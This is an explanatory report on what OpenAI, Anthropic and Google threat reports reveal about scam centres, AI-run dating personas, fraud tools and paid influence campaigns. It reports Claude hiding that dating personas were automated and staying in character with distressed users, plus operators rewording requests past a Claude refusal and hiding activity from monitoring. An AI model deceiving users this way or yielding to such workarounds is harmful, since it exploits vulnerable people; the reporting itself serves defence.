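# What AI companies' threat intelligence reports show about fraud and scams

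## The reports and what a model provider can see

Companies that run large language models ban customers who use them for crime or covert propaganda, and some publish what they found in threat reports. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) have all issued such reports since 2024. Most of the cases concern state hackers and political propaganda, and a smaller share concern fraud against ordinary people. The reports on fraud provide information that a victim's complaint cannot, because the investigators could read what the scammers typed into the models while they worked.

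The companies are reporting on their own products, and they also use the reports to argue for policies. Google's *AI and the future of national security*, the post that announced the company's first report, said defenders were still ahead "for now" and asked for trade and export policies that help American AI firms. OpenAI has tied its reports to its case for what it calls "democratic AI". That doesn't make the case studies wrong, but the companies choose the cases and have an audience in government.

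### Who publishes, and about whom

OpenAI published the first of these reports in February 2024, on hackers tied to governments. Its *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published that October, reported more than 20 operations disrupted since the start of the year. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the figure at over 40 networks.

OpenAI published its first scam cases only in February 2025, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), where they make up two of the eight case studies. Scams account for one of ten case studies in the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and two of seven in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The October 2025 report covers several scam networks in one chapter. The "over 40 networks" therefore include hackers and propagandists as well as scammers, and the evidence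 on fraud comes from far fewer networks.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven subject areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse. The section on scams and fraud covers a single case, a network of fake dating apps.

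Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, is narrower in scope than its title suggests. One chapter of findings covers government-backed hackers from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. The other covers information operations, Google's term for coordinated and deceptive attempts to influence people online, from Iran, China and Russia. There is no chapter on consumer scams. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a news account from the time, describes the same two groups and adds that Google did the research during 2024. Google's report comes closest to fraud in a passage on North Korean users who drafted cover letters and researched jobs, which Google linked to the regime's efforts to secretly place IT workers in Western companies.

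Google's method explains the gap. Its analysts started with hacking groups and propaganda networks they already tracked, matched them to activity on the Gemini web application, and then read the prompts. That search didn't cover groups such as a scam centre in Cambodia. The report therefore doesn't show whether romance scammers used Gemini in 2024, and its conclusions about how much AI helps attackers apply only to spies and propagandists.

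Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a later update published in November by the Google Threat Intelligence Group, added coverage of cyber criminals and the AI tools they advertise to each other on underground forums. These advertisements are a different sort of evidence from prompts, because they show what someone hopes to sell. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) followed in February, and for the update after that Google also drew on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business.

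### The frauds, and the idea of uplift

The scams in these reports fall mostly into four kinds. A romance-baiting scam, or "pig butchering", builds a false romantic bond and then steers the victim into a fake investment. A task scam offers a fake job with trivial tasks, such as liking posts or writing reviews, and then makes the victim pay to withdraw invented earnings. An investment scam persuades people to put money into a company or trading platform that does not exist. A recovery scam charges fraud victims fees for a promise to get their money back. Some operations mix these kinds, and OpenAI described one 2026 network as both a romance scam and a task scam. Many of the networks seem to work from scam centres, sites where many workers, some of them trafficked, run scams for an organised group.

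Uplift means how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. It is hard to measure because investigators must compare the scam they saw with one that never happened, in which the same people run the same fraud without the model.

### How a case is made

Many cases begin with a lead from outside. A tip from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, led OpenAI to investigate a task scam whose operators were translating chats between Urdu and English. In 2025 scammers texted offers of easy work to what looked like a random set of British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI named the case "Wrong Number". Within months an OpenAI investigator received another scam text, part of a batch sent to American numbers that invited people into WhatsApp investment groups. The investigator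 also received the follow-up messages, so OpenAI could compare what the victims saw with what the scammers had asked ChatGPT to write. OpenAI reported that after WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators blamed false complaints by a competitor.

AI companies also tip each other off. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign using Claude after OpenAI warned it about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform despite an earlier ban. Other cases come from a company's internal monitoring, which the reports describe in less detail.

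The next step, linking accounts, requires the most judgement. A request to translate a friendly message or fix a website does not by itself prove that the user is running a scam. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. In "Wrong Number", the same supposed employers, including a scooter-rental firm, appeared repeatedly in separate ChatGPT conversations, and members of the public had already reported those names as task scams. Investigators also use the language of the prompts, the hours at which accounts are active, and matches between the model's output and text that later appeared online. In isolated cases, OpenAI found that users in Cambodia had identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by asking for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

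Linking matters even when the model conducts the whole conversation. The instructions behind the fake dating apps read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor how the apps made money was visible in any single exchange. A reviewer who saw only one chat would have had little reason to stop it.

Then the company bans the accounts and shares indicators, technical traces that others can use to recognise the same people. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the identifiers of two apps, and gave Apple and Google further details in private. After an extortion case in 2025, Anthropic also built a classifier, an automated screening tool, to catch similar activity sooner. Companies that receive findings can also send information back. After OpenAI shared its findings on a romance-baiting network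 with other companies, Meta investigated and replied that the activity seemed to come from a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia", which OpenAI could not have learned from prompts alone. Bans have a limited effect on large operations. OpenAI acknowledges that scam centres very often try to start again with altered behaviour.

OpenAI writes up most of its cases under four headings, and they are worth knowing because each rests on evidence of a different quality.

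- **Actor** covers who was behind the accounts and where, usually with a "likely". In the Urdu case this was a cluster of accounts that appeared to operate from Cambodia.
- **Behaviour** covers how the group worked, including the other tools it used. The Urdu scammers played a "recruiter" and a "mentor", and did most of their talking on Telegram.
- **Completions**, the technical word for text that a model generates, covers what the model produced. From these messages OpenAI reconstructed the order of the scam, from the job advertisement to the excuses for not paying out.
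- **Impact** covers what the operation achieved.

Impact is the weakest heading in the fraud cases. OpenAI grades influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far a campaign spread beyond its own accounts. Investigators can check much of that spread from public posts, shares and follower counts. OpenAI has no such scale for scams, which succeed when a victim makes a private bank transfer. In the Urdu case, it inferred a low success rate from sceptical replies and messages asking why a target had gone silent, but added that at least some victims seemed to have paid.

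### What shows up in the logs

OpenAI argues that AI companies have a "unique vantage point". An email or hosting company sees an operation's equipment, and a social media company sees its posts. The company behind a chatbot may see one operator write the posts, answer the replies and repair the code in the same week.

The most detailed material on scams comes from translation. In several of OpenAI's cases, Chinese-speaking operators did not speak their victims' language, so they pasted victims' messages into the model to read them in Chinese, then wrote answers and had the model translate them back. This let OpenAI follow both sides of the conversation, including messages from "employees" who demanded their money back. A fraudster who writes fluent English and uses a chatbot only to polish an opening line reveals much less to the provider, so the published cases probably overrepresent operations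 that work across languages.

Surprisingly, the reports also show how scammers run their businesses day to day, in detail that few outsiders ever see. A scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some of its staff also asked about the criminal penalties for online scamming. In the 2026 romance and task scam, OpenAI saw daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and the sum the scammers hoped to take in a final extraction.

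### What the provider misses

First, a model provider cannot see whether money changes hands. Conversations in the 2025 romance-baiting case mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone made them. The case with the daily reports shows how easily this caveat gets lost. Its opening lines describe a scam "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Two pages later, in the impact section, OpenAI explains that the main evidence is what the scammers typed, which suggests hundreds of targets at a time and takings of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and workers who report to a supervisor may well exaggerate.

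A second gap in what a provider can see is the use of other companies' models. The first WhatsApp messages that followed the "Wrong Number" text did not seem to come from OpenAI's models; they were routine enough to send to everybody. In the dating-app network, Claude held the conversations, while a different company's model suggested replies for the human workers and another edited the pictures. Anthropic knew about this and told the other providers. A company that sees only a minor part of a scam could easily mistake the user for a harmless one.

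A provider cannot see or shut off models that run on the operator's own machines. Anthropic's clearest example is a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude for Mali's state intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so the ban ended Claude's engineering help but left the system working. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without it only because the same user came back to have status reports edited. Neither case is a fraud, but nothing would stop a scam centre from using local models too.

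A provider can have only a partial view of activity on its own service. The dating-app studio bought its access through resellers in China, which supply and rotate accounts. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their text. Anthropic found one research platform that used this arrangement to hide what its users were asking.

### Why the cases don't give rates

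The reports can't show what share of scams involve a chatbot or whether that share is growing. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI presents its cases as illustrations of trends and doesn't claim that they are a sample. Both companies can only describe the people they caught, who may be clumsier than those they missed.

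The totals are weak evidence of how much scammers use AI. OpenAI's count of disrupted operations roughly doubled between October 2024 and October 2025, but it is a running total, so it could only rise. During that period, OpenAI also said that it had greatly expanded its ability to investigate, which would turn up more networks even if criminal activity stayed the same. A "network" also has no fixed size. Nobody has counted the scammers who use ChatGPT undetected or those who use no AI, so the totals can't show what share of scammers use it. Comparisons between scams are also unreliable, because OpenAI's evidence on them is, in its own word, "fragmentary".

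One published figure does look like a rate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out, and that the protective uses number in the millions each month. If both estimates are right, scammers' uses also run to at least several hundred thousand a month. But OpenAI did not explain in the report how it had counted either kind. A "use" might be a conversation or a single message, and a scam centre that translates its chats all day would produce a great many.

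## How scam centres use chatbots to talk to victims

Most of the work in a scam centre is typing. Workers send first messages to strangers, keep up conversations with the people who answer, and then ask them for money. OpenAI calls these stages the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message, an advert or a comment on someone's post. In the zing, the scammer stirs an emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate. Romance scams use attraction, while other scams use excitement about easy money or fear of a fine. In the sting, the scammer takes the money. The stages can overlap. For example, a text that offers absurdly high wages is both a ping and a zing.

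OpenAI introduced these names in June 2025. Four months earlier, it had described its first two scam cases as sequences of six and eight steps, which fit fairly easily into the three stages. Those two cases show which work the scammers gave to ChatGPT and which they did themselves.

### A romance-baiting scam, from golf to a trading app

The network described in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) appeared to operate from Cambodia. Its members worked mainly in Chinese, while their targets read Japanese or English.

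For the ping, the scammers ran accounts on Facebook, X and Instagram under pictures of young women, at least some of them copied from real models or influencers. They looked for men who seemed to be over 40, often in medical jobs, and replied to their posts, frequently ones about golf. ChatGPT wrote the replies. These often ended in a question, which gave the man a reason to answer. The scammers were careless about timing, and some of the posts they replied to were months or years old. (A summary that OpenAI published in 2026 describes the targets as American men in their 40s. That is narrower than the original account, and it sits oddly with all the Japanese.)

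Once a man answered, the scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages rather than write them, and translation was the more frequent use overall. Sometimes they also asked it to compose a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman, using a biography that gave her name, education, job, location and hobbies. The biography typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment, so the scammers had prepared for the sting before she brought up money.

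Often within a few days, the "woman" suggested moving to a more secure messaging app. She said she didn't trust social media, or was about to go somewhere without access to it. The messages then became more affectionate. If the man asked for photos, the scammers made excuses.

The scammer first claimed that she had made a large sum in foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, usually by following the advice of a relative who worked in finance. She offered to guide the victim through the same steps, urged him to transfer money into a trading app and talked up his profits. Whenever he tried to withdraw them, he met an obstacle, such as a fee he had to pay first.

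The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate these messages too, but OpenAI doesn't report that they used it to build the app or move the money. They may not have needed help with the app. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers. One had heard from a team leader that a replica investment site cost a little over $200, including the source code.

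Many of the network's attempts failed. Some targets called out the scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments drew no reaction. OpenAI infers from sums mentioned in some chats that at least a few people paid. This evidence is thin, because a sum mentioned in a chat could also be a promise or a boast.

### A task scam with a recruiter and a mentor

The second network, described in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), is the one whose operators translated their chats between Urdu and English. Its "recruiter" handled the ping by advertising well-paid remote work on job forums. One advert offered $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours' work. The "mentor" then contacted potential employees, claimed to represent a luxury brand, and said the job was to submit five-star reviews to the brand's website. To back up the story, the scammers had websites imitating design, fashion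 and travel brands, and they used ChatGPT to proofread some of the text.

Much of the zing consisted of reassurance. The mentor told nervous recruits that the company was long established, and sometimes claimed to have fallen for a scam before but said this opportunity was safe. Recruits who stayed got access to a "training account", where they filed 25 to 35 reviews a day and watched their earnings climb. They then got a "special" or "ultimate" review with a bigger bonus, and the mentor stressed how rare it was and how lucky they were to get it.

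To withdraw the earnings, the recruit had to pay an "activation fee", if necessary with money borrowed from friends or family. The mentor became aggressive with people who balked, comparing them with more efficient workers and warning that they would lose everything they had earned. If they paid, he found a reason to ask for more. At this stage, the scammers still used ChatGPT mostly for translation. They seem to have come up with the script themselves, and they also had to supply the training account with its invented balance.

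The evidence that anyone paid is slightly better than in the romance case, because it includes online reports as well as the scammers' chats.

Both networks used ChatGPT mostly after the first contact. The mentor generated more activity than the recruiter, and the golf scammers used more prompts for private chats than for public comments. One reason is that scammers can write a cold message once and send it to thousands of people, but they have to translate a conversation line by line for each victim.

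### More languages and an invented crowd

"Wrong Number", the task scam that texted an OpenAI investigator in 2025, followed the same pattern more widely. Its Chinese-speaking operators, who were probably in Cambodia, wrote to people in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The scam centre apparently didn't need human speakers of all six languages, who would have been hard to recruit.

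The network's offer was also less plausible. It promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, which was more than 500 times the market price. OpenAI's investigators found sellers on online marketplaces who charged less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each. Few targets would have known the market price, since most people have never bought likes.

"Wrong Number" made the job look real in ways that the Urdu case did not. Some recruits received a small payment at the start. The operators encouraged other recruits to bring in new members, sometimes by hosting events such as dinners. At least once, a user asked ChatGPT to invent a conversation among several personas about their earnings, apparently to excite the real participants.

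The scammers required some recruits to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after joining, and others to pay a "handling fee". They told still others to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant", who would supposedly pay them back. In one such message, they asked for only £20.

Of the scams OpenAI reported in 2025, this one has the best evidence of real losses. Some "employees" demanded refunds, so they had presumably paid money. Those demands are more persuasive evidence than a large sum in a scammer's own message. OpenAI also saw genuine users defending the fake employers on social media. A possible reason, according to public reports, is that some of these companies charged new recruits substantial joining fees and used part of the money to pay existing workers just enough to make them stay. This evidence does not show how many people paid or how much they lost in total.

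A few months later, another network built its scam around an invented conversation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people who joined the network's WhatsApp investment groups saw half a dozen accounts chatting about investment. One posed as an expert, and the others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had produced every line and translated the whole exchange from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer try investing too. With a finished script, the operators didn't have to improvise six characters in a foreign language, and they could reuse it on everyone who joined.

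A second Cambodian network used ChatGPT for more of its writing. It had ChatGPT create detailed biographies for fake investment experts and employees of fake trading firms, then write social media posts in their voices. The operators often pasted in a target's message and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as the persona, though a person still had to relay each message between ChatGPT and the target.

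Scammers also asked for advice. A network that was very likely in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media adverts and how to hide its location. It also had ChatGPT check draft adverts against a platform's terms of service. Some Cambodian operators told the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers had come to treat as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI gave no evidence of losses in any of the October cases, so it is unclear whether the invented crowd persuaded anyone to invest.

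### Defrauding the same people twice

"False Witness" was a recovery scam. The network, which was very probably in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms that promised to recover what earlier scammers had taken. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state bar licences, and their street addresses did not appear to exist. Some "attorneys" worked for several of the firms.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write promotional posts for the firms and cold messages to targets. They also had a website that imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. Visitors who clicked to file a complaint were sent to a fake Telegram account, so victims trying to report one scam could be drawn into another.

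In "False Witness", the scammers relied on seeming to have legal authority. They still asked for translation most often, but they also asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. They used OpenAI's models to make fake attorney registration records, a fake New York State Bar Association membership card, and bogus confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. In the Urdu case, by contrast, ChatGPT had only tidied up the text on the websites that made the scam look credible.

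The scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and does not recover lost savings. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had all the money back, but then asked for a 15% "service fee" before releasing the money, along with deposits to activate an account and fees for consultations.

The scammers' messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. There is, however, outside evidence that the scheme reached the public. The FBI issued an updated warning about fictitious law firms, and at least one of the firms that the scammers impersonated published its own warning. The FBI advises people to demand notarised proof of identity from such lawyers before dealing with them further. In July 2026 it issued another alert, about scammers who posed as FBI staff on social media.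 Nearly all complainants said that the scammers had offered to recover their money or claimed to have already recovered it.

### Several scams under one roof

*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran several kinds of scam. The network worked in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds, and OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from WhatsApp. Some of the network's users built trust through dating personas and then introduced investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake bonuses from gambling platforms. A third group posed as police and told targets to pay fines for serious crimes.

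The network promised guaranteed returns, used romantic language and set urgent deadlines as needed, and it described the payments it asked for in whatever way fit the story. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate and write the chats for these roles, and to make images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and trading screens.

Judging by the scammers' own messages, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

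### The people at the keyboards

Scam centres also use chatbots to manage their own staff. The Myanmar centre from the October 2025 report used ChatGPT to manage rosters and dormitory places. Chatbot users in Poipet kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about work permits and overstayed visas. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, and to the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to run scams.

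The network also used ChatGPT to make social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. The Record's news report *OpenAI* adds that the adverts targeted people in India. OpenAI says it cannot determine any particular worker's circumstances, but these records are consistent with debt bondage, in which an employer uses debts to stop people from leaving.

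Former workers told Gressel and colleagues about threats of violence over missed quotas and about inflated charges that kept workers in debt, including one person's bill for "breathing seaside air". Duncan Okindo says that he was abducted after landing at an airport and taken to the KK Park compound in Myanmar. He told Reuters that he worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages to Americans about bogus cryptocurrency investments (Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'*, 2025).

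These testimonies matter because they don't depend on whom OpenAI happened to catch. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders specifically about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT daily. The routine tasks were translating, polishing the tone of drafts, and writing replies from a victim's chat history, which closely matches OpenAI's cases. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts in one region, so the result is weak evidence about fraudsters elsewhere.

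The interviews also show that in one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff, or roughly 260, did this kind of typing, making first contact with victims and building trust. Senior specialists then took over to extract the money, a handover that insiders described throughout the study. The use of ChatGPT in the sting is consistent with this handover, since a senior scammer may still need a translator and several people can write as the same persona.

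Some scammers now use specialised software instead of copying and pasting. An investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, carried by DVB (2026), found that this software was built mainly with ChatGPT and Gemini. It lets scammers work in dozens of languages and lets their bosses monitor them. The firm TRM Labs analysed cryptocurrency payments and found that buyers of the software took in tens of millions of dollars. That figure comes from payment records, unlike the sums in OpenAI's cases, but it does not show how much the same groups would have stolen without the software.

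Gressel and colleagues found no scam centre that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Some were testing ways for one worker to answer several victims at once, but insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an API, through which software sends requests to a model. By 2026, however, "Date Bait" and the network of fake dating apps were using automated chatbots for parts of the conversation.

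## Automated personas, fraud tools and influence campaigns for hire

The operators of "Date Bait", a romance and task scam that OpenAI reported in February 2026, used a chatbot for the first conversations with new targets, which workers had handled in earlier networks. They built it by connecting OpenAI's models to their own software through the API. Other groups went further. A Chinese app studio had Claude play thousands of dating personas at once, and marketing firms built language models into networks of fake accounts that worked for political clients.

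### A chatbot receptionist

The operators of "Date Bait" had ChatGPT write adverts for an escort and dating service called "Klub Romantis". They paid to run these on social media and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in luxury, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The adverts linked to a chatbot instructed to act as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code and a tracking link.

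On Telegram, some messages were automated and others came from human workers using ChatGPT. The "receptionist" steered the man to a dating platform with a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes. Then a human "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card, support a "chosen girl" in a competition or pay a hotel deposit. After the final payment, which the scammers called the "kill", they blocked him.

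The scammers therefore fully automated the ping stage, where most people who click on an advert will probably leave anyway and a menu is enough to keep the rest. Human scammers still pressured victims for money. OpenAI also thought that the targeted adverts the scammers bought did much to bring in victims.

In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a "data processing error", in return for a bonus of almost twice that. OpenAI's caption gives the payment as $12,000, but at roughly 16,800 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200, so the caption seems to be wrong by a factor of ten. The smaller sum also fits better with the scammers' own talk of taking thousands of dollars a day, which would take only two or three such payments.

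### A romance bot for other scammers

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a Telegram bot that its makers marketed to anyone running a romance scam, whereas the "Date Bait" operators built their chatbot for themselves. The bot gave users access to several companies' models through one set of commands. Its makers advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies, and the bot used other models to improve profile pictures. It supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, though its own notices were mostly in Chinese.

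This bot automated less of the conversation than the receptionist did. In the example that Anthropic published, a user asks for a compliment for a potential victim, and the user would still have had to send it. But the bot let scammers use Claude without opening an account with Anthropic, which also made them harder for Anthropic to detect. The company began investigating only after a lead from an independent researcher.

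Anthropic says the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. That figure doesn't show how many of them defrauded anyone, and some may only have been curious.

### Dating apps staffed by Claude

Anthropic's case GTG-15001 comes closest to full automation. An app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. Users in the United States swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were Claude personas. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio earned money by keeping people talking, which required a very large amount of conversation. It didn't pitch a fake investment or make a final demand.

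Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 169,000 a day. Each persona averaged about 36 messages a day, which a real person could easily send. Because there were at least 25,000 users, the average per user was at most 94 messages over the two weeks, or just under seven a day. The number per user probably varied widely, with many users leaving after a few messages and some staying for hundreds.

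To send the same total by hand, the studio would have needed about 280 typists working every day, if each sent one message a minute through a ten-hour shift (600 a day). This estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed, and at two minutes a message it rises to about 560. For comparison, about 260 people did this kind of typing in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied. The estimate also assumes that all 2.36 million messages were Claude's. If Anthropic counted the users' messages too, the number of typists would fall by about half.

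The studio still recruited gig workers by invitation and mixed their profiles into the same feed, mainly so that somebody could appear on a live video call or follow a user back on social media. It paid them for each message, call and follow. When a worker had a match, a weaker model from another company suggested three replies. If the worker tapped one, it was sent in place of Claude's automatic answer. Anthropic doesn't say how many workers there were, but if the share of real people in the feed held across all the profiles, there would have been around 1,600. When no worker was available, the software played pre-recorded "video". It also generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

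### Why a single chat looked harmless

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio used its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, to tell Claude never to disclose that the persona was automated. It also told Claude to deflect requests for photos or video calls and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages.

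These instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the evidence that customers were being deceived was in the adverts and the mixed feed, not in the chat. Claude also received each conversation separately, with no sign of the thousands of others.

I don't think this fully excuses the model.

The prompt included the instruction to hide the automation, and in a few of the sampled chats Claude identified the harm in its reasoning. Claude stayed in persona even in those chats, where some users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

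The studio also hid the scheme from Apple's and Google's app reviewers, who, like Claude, saw a part of the business that looked ordinary. Part of the software changed what the apps displayed while a store was reviewing them, and the developers varied the code so that automated checks would not link the 20 or so apps. They could also hide the payment route that bypassed the stores.

### Stolen data, cards and identities

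Anthropic's August 2025 report has three shorter fraud cases, all concerned with the supplies that other frauds need.

In the first, a member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to sort stealer logs, the files that malicious software collects from infected computers. Claude grouped the websites each victim visited and ranked the victim's interests to build a behavioural profile. The member was showing the method off to the forum, and Anthropic doesn't report any resulting fraud.

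The second was an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards. Its Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a system that checked whether cards still worked and switched between three checking services if one failed. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a similar shop, whose French-speaking operator added a map of the cardholders' addresses and did some of the development work using a Claude access key stolen from a company.

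The third case was a service selling synthetic identities. Anthropic says the service was operational and that Claude helped with parts of its infrastructure. The list of tactics under this case is identical to the card shop's, so the report provides little other information about the service.

### Political persuasion for paying clients

Commercial firms also sell covert political campaigns, and AI companies can measure the results of these with the Breakout Scale. A Category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform. Category 2 campaigns appear on several platforms, but there is no sign that real people pick them up. Category 3 campaigns reach several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 campaigns get into mainstream media. The top two categories are for campaigns that celebrities amplify or that provoke a political response or violence. Ben Nimmo, who devised the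 scale, now co-writes OpenAI's reports.

| Operator or campaign | Published | Subject | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, Israel | May 2024 | War in Gaza, Indian election | 2 at most |
| DigitSol, UAE and Ghana | February 2025 | Ghanaian election | 2 |
| "Sponsored Discontent", China | February 2025 | Criticism of the US in Latin America | 4 |
| Comm&Sense ("High Five"), Philippines | June 2025 | Philippine politics | 2 |
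| "Trolling Stone", partly Pakistan | February 2026 | Arrest of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | 4, low end |
| Rybar ("Fish Food"), Russia | February 2026 | Pro-Russian commentary | 3, top end |
| LKM Company, France | September 2026 | Politics on six continents | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey | September 2026 | Malaysian politics | 2 |
| Marketer in Kenya | September 2026 | Kenyan politics | 1 |

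OpenAI's first batch of influence cases included STOIC, a firm that used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, then posted them through fake accounts. The batch also included state-linked networks such as Russia's Doppelganger and China's Spamouflage. Michigan Public (2024) reported that both networks used the models to write comments in several languages, and that Spamouflage also used them to debug website code.

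DigitSol's campaign shows that follower counts can be a poor measure of real support. OpenAI linked the firm to "Empowering Ghana", a supposed youth initiative that backed Vice-President Bawumia in the 2024 election. ChatGPT wrote comments in sets of 30, and a single account would post all 30 under one of the initiative's own posts. The Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same page about Australian legislation. It is unlikely that half a million people were interested in both. On X, the initiative had 1,535 followers.

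Comm&Sense, a marketing company, had ChatGPT read posts about President Marcos of the Philippines, suggest themes for replies, and write comments of up to ten words on each theme. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments on five channels the operation had set up. On Facebook, the operation aimed to flood the comment sections of news outlets. It wrote several hundred comments for one news post, which received about 23,000 in total. ChatGPT also wrote sales pitches for the campaign, with statistics, probably for the current client and future ones. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to return after it banned them.

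Clients may be among the people these firms deceive. BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul technology company, sold access to a platform with a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one official, which Anthropic couldn't verify. A client who reads such figures as public support is mistaken, though some clients may want artificial views because looking popular is useful in itself. The reports don't cover what the firms told their clients.

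### Models that run the accounts

In most of these campaigns, a person asked a model for a batch of text and someone posted it. Anthropic's March 2025 report described a service in which Claude had a larger part. The operator sold campaigns to several clients and ran more than 100 bot accounts. Claude wrote for the bots and decided when they would comment on, like or share other people's posts. The bots interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral.

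Anthropic traced an automated network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Each site had a matching X account, and the network included more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Claude rewrote real news with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The coordination became visible in September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

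Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were, but suspects that at least one had a stake in that conflict. It describes a "heavy focus" on the Congo, though the 318 articles it counted are under 4% of the total. The better evidence is that most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to the Congo.

The BBS platform combined more functions than the others. Its operators used Claude to build profiles of voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies from census and electoral data, and to manage about a thousand fake X accounts. They also ran a fake news site and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some requests, including one it identified as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued building the platform.

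The Kenyan marketer worked on a much smaller scale, ordering tweets in batches of exactly 50. The marketer used the same template for retail brands, with a link in every fifth post, and seems to have treated politics as another product to promote.

### What carried a campaign further

"Sponsored Discontent" reached Category 4 at least partly by paying for publication. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles critical of the United States into Spanish and expand them, and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the same day. One site labelled an article as sponsored, and the operators also translated references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. Some bylines named a Chinese company, but OpenAI did not identify a client, so this may not have been a campaign for hire in the strict sense. The rating reflects how many people read those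 news sites, but OpenAI could not measure how many read the articles.

"Trolling Stone" has the same weakness. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, and its rating is based on a few articles that appeared on Argentine news sites. OpenAI could not establish how the articles got onto those sites. The operator in Pakistan had instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day, but this seems to have achieved very little.

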